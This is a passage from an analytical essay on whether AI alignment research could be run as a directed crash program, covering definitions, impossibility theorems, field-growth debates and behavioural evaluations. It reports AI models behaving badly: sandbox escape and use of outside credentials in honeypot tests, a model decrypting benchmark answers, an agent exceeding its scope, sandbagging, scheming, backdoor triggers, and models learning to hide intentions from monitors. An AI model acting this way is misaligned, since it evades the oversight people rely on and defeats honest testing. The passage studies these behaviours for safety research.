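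This alone does not prevent central direction. The genome planners set a tolerable rate of error, and an alignment program could do the same. The right rate depends on what the failures are and how many people use the system. A model that handles a billion requests a day and fails on one in a million fails 1,000 times a day. That might be acceptable if the failures are exaggerated claims of progress, but not if some are attacks on a hospital's computers. Großmann adds that one failure can spread if a system can copy itself, in which case the number of initial failures is a poor measure of the total harm.

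### Three meanings of the word

A natural kind, such as gold, is a category that exists whether or not anyone finds it useful. A chemist who learns how one piece of gold reacts with an acid knows how other pieces will react. Weeds are just plants that gardeners don't want, so a chemical that kills one may not harm another. If misalignment is more like weeds than gold, a program can't assume that a remedy for one failure will work on the rest.

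Dung says in *Values in science and AI alignment research* that it is unclear whether alignment research has a unified subject matter about which it can establish general causal claims. Still, some experiments produce results that other researchers can build on. In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to misbehave only when a prompt contained a particular trigger, and found that standard alignment methods sometimes failed to remove the behaviour. This is a general finding about those methods, although behaviour that researchers train in deliberately may be harder or easier to remove than behaviour that a model picks up by accident.

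People also use the word for different goals. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, distinguish three:

- Task reliability. An AI is aligned if it does what its developers or users want it to do. This idea does not rest on any particular threat.
- Social judiciousness. An AI is misaligned if its outputs, in the setting where people use it, create or worsen undesirable social trends. The harm may come from incompetence, as when a face recognition system makes more errors on dark-skinned people, or from competence, as when someone uses a very persuasive model for propaganda.
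- Takeover avoidance. An AI is misaligned if it optimises for undesirable effects in the real world. The threat is a very capable system that pursues an objective contrary to human interests and hides it until people can no longer interfere.

Jha and colleagues argue that these goals can conflict. Their main example is work to stop language models from hallucinating. Fewer hallucinations mean less misinformation, which is good for social judiciousness. But a model with a more accurate picture of the world may also understand its own situation better. If it has a hidden objective, that understanding may help it work against its overseers or deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities. Researchers concerned with takeover might therefore oppose the work unless it came with specific countermeasures.

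Jha and colleagues argue for this conflict but leave future experiments to measure how much reducing hallucinations improves the abilities a model would need for scheming. The effect could be tiny, and almost any gain in competence raises the same worry. Other conflicts are easier to see. A recommendation system that maximises clicks may do exactly what its developers intended while making its users addicted or politically polarised, so it is reliable but not socially judicious.

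Jha and colleagues conclude that no single ideal can unify the three goals, because one intervention can advance one goal and set back another. This doesn't follow, because the requirements for the Admiralty's battleship also conflicted, and its planners could still trade one against another. The directors of an alignment program, however, would have no agreed way to make such trade-offs. Someone who worries mainly about takeover and someone who worries mainly about biased policing would disagree about how much misinformation to accept for a small reduction in the risk of takeover.

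Evidence could narrow that disagreement. Almost nobody wants an AI takeover, as Jha and colleagues point out, so researchers who give it low priority must mostly think it is unlikely. Some projects also serve more than one goal. Filtering harmful material out of training data may help with both social harms and takeover without making models much less useful. Outside evaluation of models might also serve several goals, but an order for "alignment audits" could produce tests for demographic bias when the buyer wanted to know whether a model can copy itself to other computers.

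### Who may set the target?

Alignment is partly a technical problem. Even if everyone agreed on what an AI system should do, nobody would know how to make a very capable one do it reliably. The question is how much of the alignment problem would remain if engineers solved this part.

LaCroix compares alignment to a standard problem in economics, in which a principal, such as an employer, delegates work to an agent, such as an employee. The agent may have the wrong objective, or the principal may be unable to see what the agent is doing. AI usually also has several principals, since developers, users, regulators and the people a system affects want different things. These difficulties combine in predictive policing. Developers use past arrests as a proxy for crime, but arrests also depend on where the police patrol. The residents of heavily policed areas suffer from the system's errors and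 have the least power to correct them. Engineers could find a better proxy and make the system easier to inspect, but they could not settle how much the residents' interests should count against those of the police department that bought it.

Technical alignment means making a system pursue the goals its designers intend. Dung argues that values enter this work in two ways. If so, leaving technical alignment to experts and the choice of goals to a political process would not keep value judgments out of the experts' work.

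First, many of its findings are what philosophers call mixed claims, which are claims about cause and effect in which the definition of some variable includes a value judgement. "This training method makes models more helpful" is an example. Dung cites a well-known 2022 paper in which Anthropic did not define helpfulness and left paid raters to judge it. But raters may prefer short, easy answers when a longer, more demanding one would have helped them more. The same experiment could then count as a success on one view of helpfulness and a failure on another.

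Second, researchers have to decide how much evidence to demand, which depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose researchers estimate from the evidence that a model has a 95% chance of being safe. If releasing an unsafe model would be nine times as bad as withholding a safe one, a director should release any model with more than a 90% chance of being safe, including this one. If it would be ninety-nine times as bad, the threshold is 99%, and the director should withhold this model. Two directors who agree on all the science could therefore make opposite decisions if they disagree about how bad each mistake would be.

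One objection is that researchers can keep values out of their findings by stating them conditionally, for example by saying that if helpfulness means what raters prefer, then this method increases it. Dung replies that they seldom do so. None of the abstracts of the experimental studies in Dung's overview of the field describes any of its assumptions as ethical. That is a small sample, but *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a review of 94 papers, also criticizes researchers for often pursuing value alignment without saying what they mean by human values. A central program could help by requiring conditional reporting in its contracts, though it would still have to choose which conditions to act on.

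Dung does not think any one group should make these choices. Dung thinks researchers should state their value judgements and expose them to criticism from ethicists and the public, for instance through citizens' panels, in which a representative group hears from experts and then deliberates. Public opinion, in Dung's view, should inform research and modestly constrain it, without dictating it. Dung also wants more public funding, because the companies that lead alignment research sell the models and have a motive to neglect work that would hurt their profits.

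Others disagree about how much authority the public should have. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, argue that the main current methods, including training on people's ratings or a written list of principles, do not give a model's answers political legitimacy where people reasonably disagree about morality. *Managing Values in Science* (2026), which is about science in general, argues that systematically tying researchers' value judgements to democratically endorsed ones would weaken science. Großmann discusses Gabriel and Keeling's compromise, which is to align AI with principles that emerge from a fair process. This avoids having to find the one correct set of values, but people would still have to agree on what makes a process fair.

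If Dung is right, a technical committee should not set a national program's target alone. A legislature could decide what the program is for and how much risk is tolerable, and leave researchers free to choose their methods and report unwelcome results. But Dung also favours a variety of funders, partly so that researchers with different values will notice one another's assumptions. A program with a single budget and a single judge would tend to remove that variety, even if the money was public.

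### What the impossibility results prove

In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann argues that alignment is not well defined, that no one could solve it in general even if it were, and that solving it for individual systems would not make society safe. Großmann uses "not solvable" to mean that no one can guarantee that a complex system will meet its target in every situation it might face in open-ended use.

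Part of the evidence is a mathematical proof that no program can correctly determine, for every other program, whether it would ever delete a certain file. Suppose such an inspection program existed. Given any program *P*, we could write a new one that runs *P* without letting it touch the file, and then deletes the file if *P* finishes. We could then find out whether *P* ever finishes by inspecting the new program. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can work this out for every *P*, so the inspection program cannot exist. Mathematicians call such a question undecidable.

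Großmann cites a 2026 paper by Agarwal that applies this kind of reasoning to AI. The paper shows that checking an alignment property over all possible inputs is undecidable for systems that can, in principle, carry out any computation. For simpler networks, where information flows only from input to output, the problem is NP-hard. An algorithm could eventually solve it, but in the worst cases the running time of every known algorithm grows extremely fast as the problem gets larger. Agarwal also shows that a finite number of observations generally cannot certify such a property when the range of possible inputs is unlimited.

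These results concern worst cases, as Großmann acknowledges. They rule out a single procedure that can check every system, but they do not show that any particular system is impossible to check. For example, we can easily see that a program that prints "hello" and stops will never delete the file.

The exact wording of the theorems therefore matters. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) proves that no universal procedure can certify the safety of highly expressive systems infallibly, completely and tractably, which roughly means never passing an unsafe system, never failing a safe one, and finishing in a practical amount of time. Engineers could give up completeness by using a procedure that passes only systems it can prove safe, and then try to build systems simple enough to pass. Nobody knows how to build such a system with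 the abilities of today's leading models, but the theorem does not rule it out.

Guaranteed Safe AI, a proposal that takes a similar approach, would combine a mathematical model of the world, a statement of what counts as safe, and a verifier that checks the AI against both. Großmann objects that the guarantee would only be as good as the model of the world. This objection is serious for an AI that gives political advice, but less so for one that controls a pump.

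*The Alignment Trap* (2025) goes much further, calling a safety-critical AI system a logical impossibility on the grounds that safety-critical engineering requires a complete list of the ways a system can fail. But aircraft engineers have no complete list either, and crashes have revealed kinds of failure they had not listed. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), a survey favorable to this kind of work, found that some theorems are too specific or rest on unstated assumptions that limit their use.

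Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, prove a different kind of limit, which concerns helping people and avoiding harm, two goals that developers commonly set for the same model. When they told Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 that they wanted to make a coworker unhappy, it refused to help. When they said they expected a coworker to do this to them, it listed likely tactics, which a malicious person could copy.

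Their main theorem concerns a defender and an attacker with exactly opposed interests. An AI cannot tell which of them is asking for advice, so both can read what it gives. The attacker can compute anything the defender can, and can also solve systems of linear equations. If the advice lets the defender work out her best strategy, the attacker can work it out too, then solve a system of linear equations to find his own best strategy. So an AI that helps the defender as much as possible in every such game cannot keep the attacker from his best strategy in any of them.

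The paper's treasure-hunting example is simpler. Treasure lies in one of two places with equal probability, each player searches one place, and they split the treasure if they both find it. Without advice, each gets half on average. If only the defender learns where it is, she gets all of it when the attacker guesses wrong and half when he guesses right, which averages three-quarters. If both learn, each gets half again, so public advice does not help her.

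There are ways around this conflict. Mattsson and colleagues describe another game in which revealing everything leaves the defender with half, but revealing only some of the facts gives her three-quarters. The AI might also learn who is asking, and companies already restrict some powerful models to approved users. For a central program, the best way to make a model both helpful and harmless may therefore be to change who can use it, which researchers who only train models cannot do.

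Großmann's third claim, that aligning individual systems is not enough, relies more on experiments. In one, Shen and colleagues (2026) compared single AI agents with organisations of several agents, all built from models that Anthropic had trained to follow its written principles. The organisations were better at achieving business goals but did worse on ethical criteria. Großmann concedes that none of these experiments shows that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with, so their flaws may just have become more visible in a group. Even so, a program that tested only single models would have missed the problem. This is a reason to add the alignment of groups as a second target, but it does not make the alignment of individual systems any less well defined.

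### Would a narrower target do?

The remaining assumption is that alignment can be clearly defined and measured. Großmann gives a reason to fix any measure in advance. Suppose an AI had invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2000. It might have done just what its developers wanted. If transformers later caused great harm, someone could then call that AI misaligned, but no test in 2000 could have detected this. If people can always redefine the target after something goes wrong, no one can show that a research program has succeeded.

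Supporters of a crash program can reasonably reply that it needs one agreed target, not an agreed meaning of the word "alignment". The planners of the Human Genome Project did not have to settle what counts as a gene, and biologists still disagree about it. Carlsmith's *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* also lowers the bar, since its definition of a solution requires that people be able to get a significant portion of the benefits of superintelligence from some superintelligent agents, not all the benefits from every one. An alignment program could go further and adopt a single negative target, such as "the model is not scheming".

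The reply avoids several of the difficulties. People can want less scheming even if it isn't a natural kind or the only thing wrong with AI. Developers who want reliable products, critics who worry about social harms and researchers who fear a takeover all have reason to object to a model that secretly works towards its own objective. The target can also be a matter of degree, since a program could aim to keep scheming below a set rate in specified conditions.

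But somebody still has to define scheming. The usual definition refers to a hidden objective, so it assumes that we can tell what a model is pursuing. *The Ghost in the Grammar* (Costa, 2026) criticises researchers who attribute intentions to language models without examining the concept, and argues that this affects how they design their experiments as well as how they interpret them. A research program could instead list forbidden behaviour, such as switching off a monitor and then denying it. The list would be easier to apply, but it would miss any scheme that its writers had not thought of. A definition based on a hidden objective also has to specify whom the objective is hidden from. For example, a shop's AI assistant that follows orders not to mention a cheaper product is hiding something from the customer, but not from the shop.

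The next difficulty is that proving a negative takes a lot of evidence. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) observes that most AI research demonstrates what a system can do, whereas alignment research must show what nobody can make it do. If a model never schemes in *n* independent tests, we can be 95% confident that its rate of scheming in such tests is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would therefore take about three million tests without a failure. Even then, the result would apply only to situations like those in the tests.

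A program could also make the problem worse by rewarding the wrong thing. In a 2025 experiment cited by both Großmann and Jha et al., Baker and colleagues found that training a model against a monitor of its written reasoning can teach it to hide its intentions. If a director paid teams to lower the measured rate of scheming, some of the drop might come from models getting better at hiding it. The director could reduce this risk by keeping the final tests from the people who train the models.

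Even real success at detecting scheming would leave out much of the alignment problem. The agent that knowingly exceeded its scope in the Hugging Face incident was apparently doing its assigned job by forbidden means, with no hidden objective, so it might have passed a test for scheming. A recommendation system that openly maximises clicks might also pass, and so might an obedient model used by someone who wants to seize power. The cancer virus program also had a narrow target that its planners agreed on, but most human cancers turned out to have other causes.

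So the reply answers the objection that people must agree about alignment before anyone can direct research on it. They would still have to agree on whether a test detects scheming in the models that matter, which is hard, but experiments can at least address the question. If the program succeeded, a government that had spent billions on it would be tempted to announce that its researchers had solved alignment, and to let companies release models on that basis. Friederich and Dung warn about this kind of haste. The program's founders could guard against it by stating at the start which risks a model that passes the test might still pose.

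## Why do some researchers doubt that more people and money would help yet?

A government could adopt a narrow target, such as preventing scheming, and still not know what to do with a thousand new researchers. Many alignment researchers call their field pre-paradigmatic, meaning that its members do not yet agree on the problems, the methods or the standards for good work. If they are right, a large budget could pay for a lot of research without bringing a solution much closer.

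### What a manager needs from a paradigm

The term comes from Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). For Kuhn, a paradigm is a piece of successful research that other scientists take as a model for their own, along with its theory, instruments and typical problems. In one of his examples, experimenters in the early eighteenth century disagreed about which electrical effects were basic, and each had to defend a whole theory from the beginning. In the 1740s Benjamin Franklin explained the Leyden jar, a bottle that stores electric charge, far better than his rivals could. Most electrical researchers eventually adopted his approach, stopped arguing about foundations, and studied particular effects in much more detail.

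Without a paradigm, a manager has trouble dividing, comparing and combining work. In the bomb project, purer graphite and a better arrangement of the uranium both raised *k*, so Fermi could compare a chemist's contribution with a physicist's. The director of an alignment program might receive a theorem about idealised reasoners, a training method that reduces false reports of success, and a tool for reading a model's internal activity, but would have no common measure of how much each one helps. The theorem may not even apply to the model the other two teams studied. According to the finalization thesis, a field without a paradigm is still in its exploratory phase.

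*Pre-paradigmatic*, a short definition of the term, adds that researchers in agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents are and how they reason, agree on a cluster of problems. But they lack agreed concepts for tackling them, so much of their work is looking for definitions. A director can hardly set a deadline for a good definition, because people usually can't tell that one is good until they see what they can do with it.

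The researcher Thomas Kwa thinks his colleagues have drawn the wrong lesson from Kuhn. Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, had advised people in a pre-paradigmatic field to spend a lot of effort explaining their ways of thinking to one another. Kwa replies that paradigms win by solving problems the whole group already considers acute, as Franklin's did. So researchers should find out which problems the rival schools all think important, and then solve one in their own way. A central body could help by asking the leaders of each school which problems they think important and funding work on any problems that appear on every list.

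Kwa also thinks that alignment researchers should pay less attention to Kuhn and more to engineering projects such as Apollo. Kuhn wrote about sciences that aim at discovery, whereas alignment researchers want to build a superintelligence that is good for humanity, and disagree mostly about how to do it. But their agreement on that goal is fairly limited, since they still dispute what "alignment" means.

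### Do alignment researchers stack?

In early 2023 Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued that alignment researchers do not "stack", meaning that four times as many of them could not finish the job in about a quarter of the time. He considered people who had founded their own lines of research, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, and did not see them speeding up each other's work. He said that new researchers with the vision to lead usually started new lines of research too. Soares guessed that assistants and good support might double a leader's speed, but he had tried several ways of getting leaders to work in the same direction, and all had failed.

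Soares explains that the range of possible approaches is enormous and most people cannot make progress without an intuition to guide them. Such intuitions are rare, and two people seldom have the same one. In his deliberately crude model, every approach would succeed, but only after thirty years of study, so a hundred extra leaders would not save a single year. Real approaches take different amounts of time, so extra leaders would help a little, but he expected the gain to be far less than proportional.

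The benefit of more people and money depends on how much of the work has to happen in sequence. Suppose an approach is equally likely to succeed at any moment, however long people have worked on it, and takes thirty years on average. With *n* independent approaches, the average wait for the first success is 30/*n* years. Ten leaders working separately would need three years on average, the same as if their efforts combined perfectly. If every approach instead requires ten years of groundwork, followed by a random wait that averages twenty years, the average wait for the first success is 10 + 20/*n* years. That is twelve years for ten leaders and still slightly over ten for a thousand.

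Soares's argument is therefore a stronger case against a short deadline than against a large budget. A director who accepted it would start many approaches early instead of assigning everyone to the most promising one. His standard for stacking is also very demanding, since few large projects finish in a quarter of the time with four times the staff.

Other researchers replied that some alignment work already had room for new people. Several groups were working on interpretability and on scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI on tasks that people cannot easily check), and both areas had grown substantially. The researchers added that a research direction may be unproductive if someone spends years on it without persuading anyone to join.

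*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) supports the claim about growth, estimating that full-time technical safety staff doubled from about 300 in 2022 to 600 in 2025. Organisations it classes under interpretability had about 120 staff, while the active ones in agent foundations, the area closest to Soares's work, had eight. It lists MIRI's technical research as having closed in 2024. These numbers are rough, since they come from staff pages and guesswork, and each organisation appears under only one heading. They show where new people could find work, but not whether that work shortened the time to a solution.

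Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023) appeared a month after Soares's argument and called for a much larger organised effort. Aschenbrenner estimated that there were about 300 alignment researchers, compared with perhaps 100,000 people working on machine learning, and that OpenAI's team for aligning superhuman systems had about seven people. He thought the lack of progress was almost no evidence of how hard alignment was, because an effort of that size could not have built GPT-4 either. In his view, alignment was a machine learning problem on which people could now run experiments, so excellent machine learning researchers could contribute. He wanted billion-dollar projects on the scale of the Moon landing or Operation Warp Speed, the American program that accelerated COVID-19 vaccines.

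Aschenbrenner was surely right that a few hundred people had not given the alignment problem a fair try. But the developers of COVID-19 vaccines could count infections in a trial, and he had no comparable test for alignment. His survey of the field found no research direction that he considered on track. He compared interpretability to making a nuclear reactor safe by doing particle physics, and described the leading plan, which was to use AI to help supervise stronger AI, as close to improvisation. A director who read that survey would have good reasons to look for new ideas, but would find few projects in it to fund with a billion dollars.

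### Selection for tractable problems

The field had grown by the end of 2024, but Wentworth thought it had grown in the wrong places. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (Wentworth, 2024), he wrote that his hope of the field acquiring a good paradigm was "basically dead". He argued that most researchers were like the drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight, where he can see, although he lost them in the park.

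Wentworth's main explanation is selection. He imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob, each with a few months of funding. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows when the evidence people see may be misleading, for instance because someone has tampered with a camera. She learns why the problem is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to governance. Bob works on debate, a method in which AI systems argue in front of a judge. He produces some small but tangible results, so he continues and funders support him, even though it is very hard to measure whether those results matter.

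This effect could be strong. Suppose fifty newcomers choose a hard problem and fifty choose an easy one, and each year 80% of those on the hard problem give up, compared with 20% of those on the easy one. After three years, about 26 people would still be working on the easy problem and probably nobody on the hard one, even though no one had decided that the easy problem was more important.

Wentworth thinks selection also operates inside AI companies. If a chief executive who wants to win the race hears from two safety experts, and only one has views that can be stretched to permit racing, the company will probably adopt that expert's views. He also offers a psychological explanation, in which a third newcomer, Carol, briefly considers how to detect a problem without trusting any sensor, sees nowhere to start, and returns to something easier. She may tell herself that the easier work will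 help a little, or that future AI systems will solve the rest. He proposes recruiting people with roughly the technical skill of a physics postdoc, who he believes can see how to approach the hard problems, and letting them form a largely separate community.

This explains how a field could neglect its most important problems, but it is not evidence that alignment researchers have done so. Wentworth assumes they have and says he is not trying to convince people of it. He also grants that the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones. The psychological part is especially hard to test, because he expects researchers who defend the easier work to rationalise it, whether or not their defence is sound. *A rocket interpretability analogy* includes a more mundane account, in which what companies fund early on depends on what appeals to research leaders and which good researchers are available.

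Still, the selection argument is a serious warning for a crash program. A director who paid by milestone would reward Bob every quarter and drop Alice, which would speed up the process Wentworth describes. A director could instead slow it down by giving people like Alice several years of funding and giving them credit for clear explanations of why an approach fails. A large private foundation could do this too, but doing so would be hard to defend in a program with a public deadline.

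### Diamonds as a target

Theorists had tried to state the hard problem as a definite target nearly a decade earlier. In *Diamond maximizer*, Yudkowsky (2015) asked for a description of a program that, given an unphysically large but finite computer, would make about as much diamond as any agent physically could. Human values are complicated and disputed, so he replaced them with a goal he could define in terms of physics, to see which difficulties remained.

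He defined the amount of diamond as the number of carbon atoms bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. A carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons, and a possible history of the universe scores more highly the longer its carbon atoms spend bonded in this way. Unlimited computing removes the practical problem of searching through plans. Even so, Yudkowsky listed several difficulties:

- The program must find diamonds in whatever picture of the world it learns. If its designers wrote the goal in terms of atoms and it later describes the world as quantum fields, something has to settle which patterns in the fields count as carbon. He called this ontology identification.
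- It must understand that it runs on a physical computer, which a falling anvil could destroy.
- It must keep the same goal when it modifies itself or builds other agents.
- It must make good decisions when other agents can predict what it will do.

He also proposed an easier version, in which the computer is outside the universe and nobody can predict the program. Ontology identification might then be the only major difficulty left, but nobody knew how to solve that either.

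Soares turned the idea into a benchmark in MIRI's *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory* at the end of 2015. He imagined people who had aircraft but no calculus and wanted to reach the Moon. He argued that they should first work out how fast to fire a cannonball so that it would orbit a perfectly round, airless Earth, even though nobody planned to travel by cannon. Likewise, he thought researchers would have completed a large share of alignment research if they could program an immensely powerful computer, equipped with money and an automated factory, to pursue a goal as simple as making diamond. He thought it was harder to make a system reliably pursue any goal at all than to choose which goal it should pursue.

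The diamond target nearly defines success. A chemist could tell whether a lump of carbon was diamond, and the definition of the score is missing only details. But researchers would deliver a program and a convincing argument that it would work, and nobody has specified what that argument must prove.

Outsiders could not test the result, because the computer it requires cannot exist and a program that succeeded would presumably take apart people and cities for their carbon. A formal proof would be a good substitute for a test, but it would need a mathematical account of how the program recognises diamond in an unfamiliar universe, which is much of what researchers were supposed to discover. Until someone finds that account, judges can only evaluate proposals by reasoning about them, which Carlsmith considers a comparatively weak way to evaluate research.

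Researchers disagree about whether success would serve the real aim. Soares argued that most of the difficulty lay in directing a system towards any goal at all. Replying to a similar view in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* (2025), Carlsmith argues that developers need systems that follow instructions safely, not ones that pursue a long-term goal extremely hard, and that this tolerates much more error. A small mistake in the definition of diamond could be disastrous if a system optimised for it without limit, but an assistant that slightly misunderstands a request can often be corrected. The diamond target is also far from current practice, because developers train models rather than writing their goals as formulas.

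The work is easier to divide than it might seem, since Yudkowsky's list already breaks it into subproblems and the easier version isolates one of them. It is much less clear that the separate solutions could be combined, because a solution for a computer outside the universe might fail for one inside it, where the program can change itself.

The target comes closest to meeting the first condition and fails the second, and it is unclear whether it meets the third or fourth. It was useful as a research question because it showed that alignment is not simple even when the goal is, but it would have been a poor basis for a contract.

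### What had changed by 2026

Two reasons for demanding deep theory have weakened. In the 2010s many researchers thought they would have to align a powerful system correctly on the first attempt, and doubted that AI could learn human values at all. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, from early 2026, reports that developers have improved models in small steps and could learn from failures along the way. Models also learn to understand human values well from their training text, though understanding a value is different from acting on it. The safety researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso became so confident in existing methods that he left his job in December 2025, seeing no point in more speculative work.

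Transformer also reports that researchers now do many experiments like that of Hubinger and colleagues, in which they deliberately produce misbehaviour in a model and then try to remove it. This helps newcomers work on shared problems, because several teams can try different remedies on the same model and compare the results, which they could not do with the diamond problem. Greenblatt says that basic methods of scalable oversight have worked better than he expected, and that the risk depends heavily on how hard people try. This supports Aschenbrenner's view.

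The premise that has held up best is that nobody knows whether these methods will work on systems far more capable than their overseers. Jan Leike, who now leads alignment science at Anthropic, said that researchers were still doing alignment "on easy mode" because models were not really superhuman. His remark is already dated in mathematics, where frontier models had settled the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known geometry problem, by June. But more capable models make it more urgent to know whether people can oversee them.

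Some developers are going ahead without a theory. In 2025 Anthropic published a defence of an approach called Bumpers, which relies on perhaps half a dozen separate safeguards and on trial and error. It concedes that the approach largely gives up on confident, principled arguments for safety, and that developers who keep using the same tests will select for models that pass them.

Soares's claim about stacking has weakened where researchers can agree on a common argument to fill in. Pfau (2025), in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, describes how the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team tries to do this. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use, and the team's example relies on debate. This safety case needs rules under which honesty is the debaters' best strategy once neither can gain by changing tactics. It also needs evidence that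 training has brought the models to that point, and that a model has not avoided some behaviour in training to escape correction. It must also rule out a model whose answers each look reasonable but which steadily steers its users away from something they ought to find.

A mathematician can work on the rules of debate while other teams study training, and each can see where their results fit. This is a good answer to the complaint that nobody can divide alignment work, although Pfau says the team is still far from the guarantees about training that it wants. It also challenges Wentworth's view, since he chose debate as his example of work that makes no progress on the main problem. He may still be right if the other parts of the argument prove as hard as Alice's problem.

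By June 2026 some leaders of separate approaches were starting to work together. *Resolution (fka Sequent)* (2026) announced a nonprofit led by Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on debate at the UK institute, together with Daniel Murfet and others from Timaeus, a group that studies the mathematics of how neural networks learn. They expect each line of work to fill gaps in the other. For example, theory might show whether ordinary training can reach the honest outcome that debate is meant to produce. They want 40 to 80 staff within two years and an initial $100–150 million. They have not yet shown that the combination works. They also plan to give each research director substantial autonomy, which suggests that they see limits to how closely leaders can work together.

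Wentworth's own line of research remains small and hard to direct. *The Plan* (2025) sets out his search for "natural abstractions", ways of summarising the world that any intelligent observer would find useful. In a box of gas, for example, chaotic collisions soon destroy almost all information about individual molecules, so a human and a superintelligence would both do best to describe the gas by its energy, volume and number of particles. If the same holds for more complicated things, an AI's concepts might match ours closely enough for people to pick out the right one, which would help with ontology identification. But he calls the search for the next step "wide open, very exploratory", and a critic replied that progress looked slow compared with his own forecasts. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that one to ten people work on the subject full-time.

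People who can lead new research are still scarce. *Resolution (fka Sequent)* lists the shortage of experienced researchers who could help found new teams among the bottlenecks to spending the available money. Its founders admit that they may worsen the shortage by recruiting from the same small group. They hope AI agents will do much of the other work, but they don't plan to train people early in their careers, who might have become the next leaders. A crash program that hired the same way would run into the shortage faster and take many of its leaders from approaches that Soares wanted people to keep exploring separately.

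## Are evaluations and containment concrete enough to order to specification?

A director who cannot find people able to start new lines of research could still order tests of how models behave and safeguards that limit the damage when models behave badly. An engineer could seemingly deliver both under a contract, though for tests this depends largely on whether they must measure what a model can do or what it would do.

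### Testing what a model can do

A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something, such as find a security flaw in a program, while an alignment evaluation tests whether it would do something if it had the chance, such as break a rule to finish a job.

Capability tests are easier to commission because the buyer can write down the task, the score and the pass mark. One of Anthropic's tests asks models to rediscover 1,829 software flaws already published by others. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them, compared with 81.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. A contract for this test would list the flaws, the tools and time allowed, the rule for counting a find, and a pass mark of, say, 90%. Outsiders could check the result because the flaws are already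 public.

Governments already run such tests as a standing program. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on the institute's research on more than 30 leading systems, covering their abilities in areas including cybersecurity, chemistry and biology.

A success on a capability test is hard to fake. A model that finds a flaw must be able to find it, whatever its motives, unless it has seen the answer. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes such cases, in which a model that was supposed to search the web for obscure facts instead recognised the benchmark and decrypted its answers. Designers can deal with this by guarding the answers better.

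Failing a capability test is weaker evidence about a model's abilities than passing one. The model may lack the ability, the testers may have given it poor tools, or it may have deliberately underperformed. Such a test therefore gives a lower limit on what a model can do, but a buyer worried about a dangerous ability wants an upper limit.

A buyer cannot work out where to put the pass mark from the score alone, even if the score is good. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) discusses an exercise in which teams of experts used Mythos 5.2 on biological scenarios. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, but no team's report has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed its next threshold for biological risk. Mowshowitz agreed, but complained that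 the company had not said what result would have crossed it. Anthropic could fix this by publishing a number in advance, but to choose one it would need some theory of how much real danger each extra point on the test represents.

### Anthropic's sandbox test

Agents often work in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks they can reach. Sandboxes sometimes have unnoticed holes, so Anthropic tests what its models do when they find one. According to Pogorelec, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for the older Mythos 5.

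*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes how Anthropic builds these scenarios. Each one gives the model a routine task in a weakened sandbox and places something outside that would help it finish. The instructions may add urgency, but they never tell or allow the model to leave the sandbox. A second, stronger sandbox surrounds the first to protect real systems. *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* (Loupia, 2026) reports more than 1,700 scenarios.

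This looks like a test that a director could order. But the score depends heavily on what the testers count. A Chinese news report by 杨 (2026), *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, distinguishes three levels of behaviour:

- The model reaches outside the sandbox or tries to. Anthropic's newest models did this in 21% to 32% of scenarios.
- The model uses something it finds there. The 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 seems to belong at this level.
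- The model uses it without reasonable grounds for thinking that it may. The newest models did this in 0.6% to 1.6% of scenarios, compared with 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 25.8% for Mythos 5.

A supplier who had promised a rate "below 2%" would have failed badly on the first count, failed narrowly on the second, and passed on the third. The third is probably closest to what a buyer cares about, but it requires the most judgement, because someone has to decide what the model had reasonable grounds to think.

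The improvement since Mythos 5, a difference between 39% and 3.1%, is far too large to be chance. If all 1,700 scenarios were independent, the margin of error for a measured rate of 3.1% would be about 0.8 percentage points. The true margin is probably wider because the scenarios share only 26 sandboxes, so the difference between 3.1% and 3.3% is too small to be meaningful.

The test also helped Anthropic's engineers find remedies. O'Rahilly and Kaviani found that simple measures made models reach outside the sandbox up to 96% less often. One was to tell the model plainly what the sandbox was and what rules applied. When the engineers combined this with a way for the model to report holes and an automatic check on its actions, unjustified use fell to 0.1% for Mythos 5 and to zero for the five other models. A central program would want many results like this. But Anthropic warns that the rates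 describe these scenarios and are not probabilities of misbehaviour in ordinary use.

### What a score means when the model suspects a test

Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, and Anthropic concedes that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that, in a separate test, a pre-release version of the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

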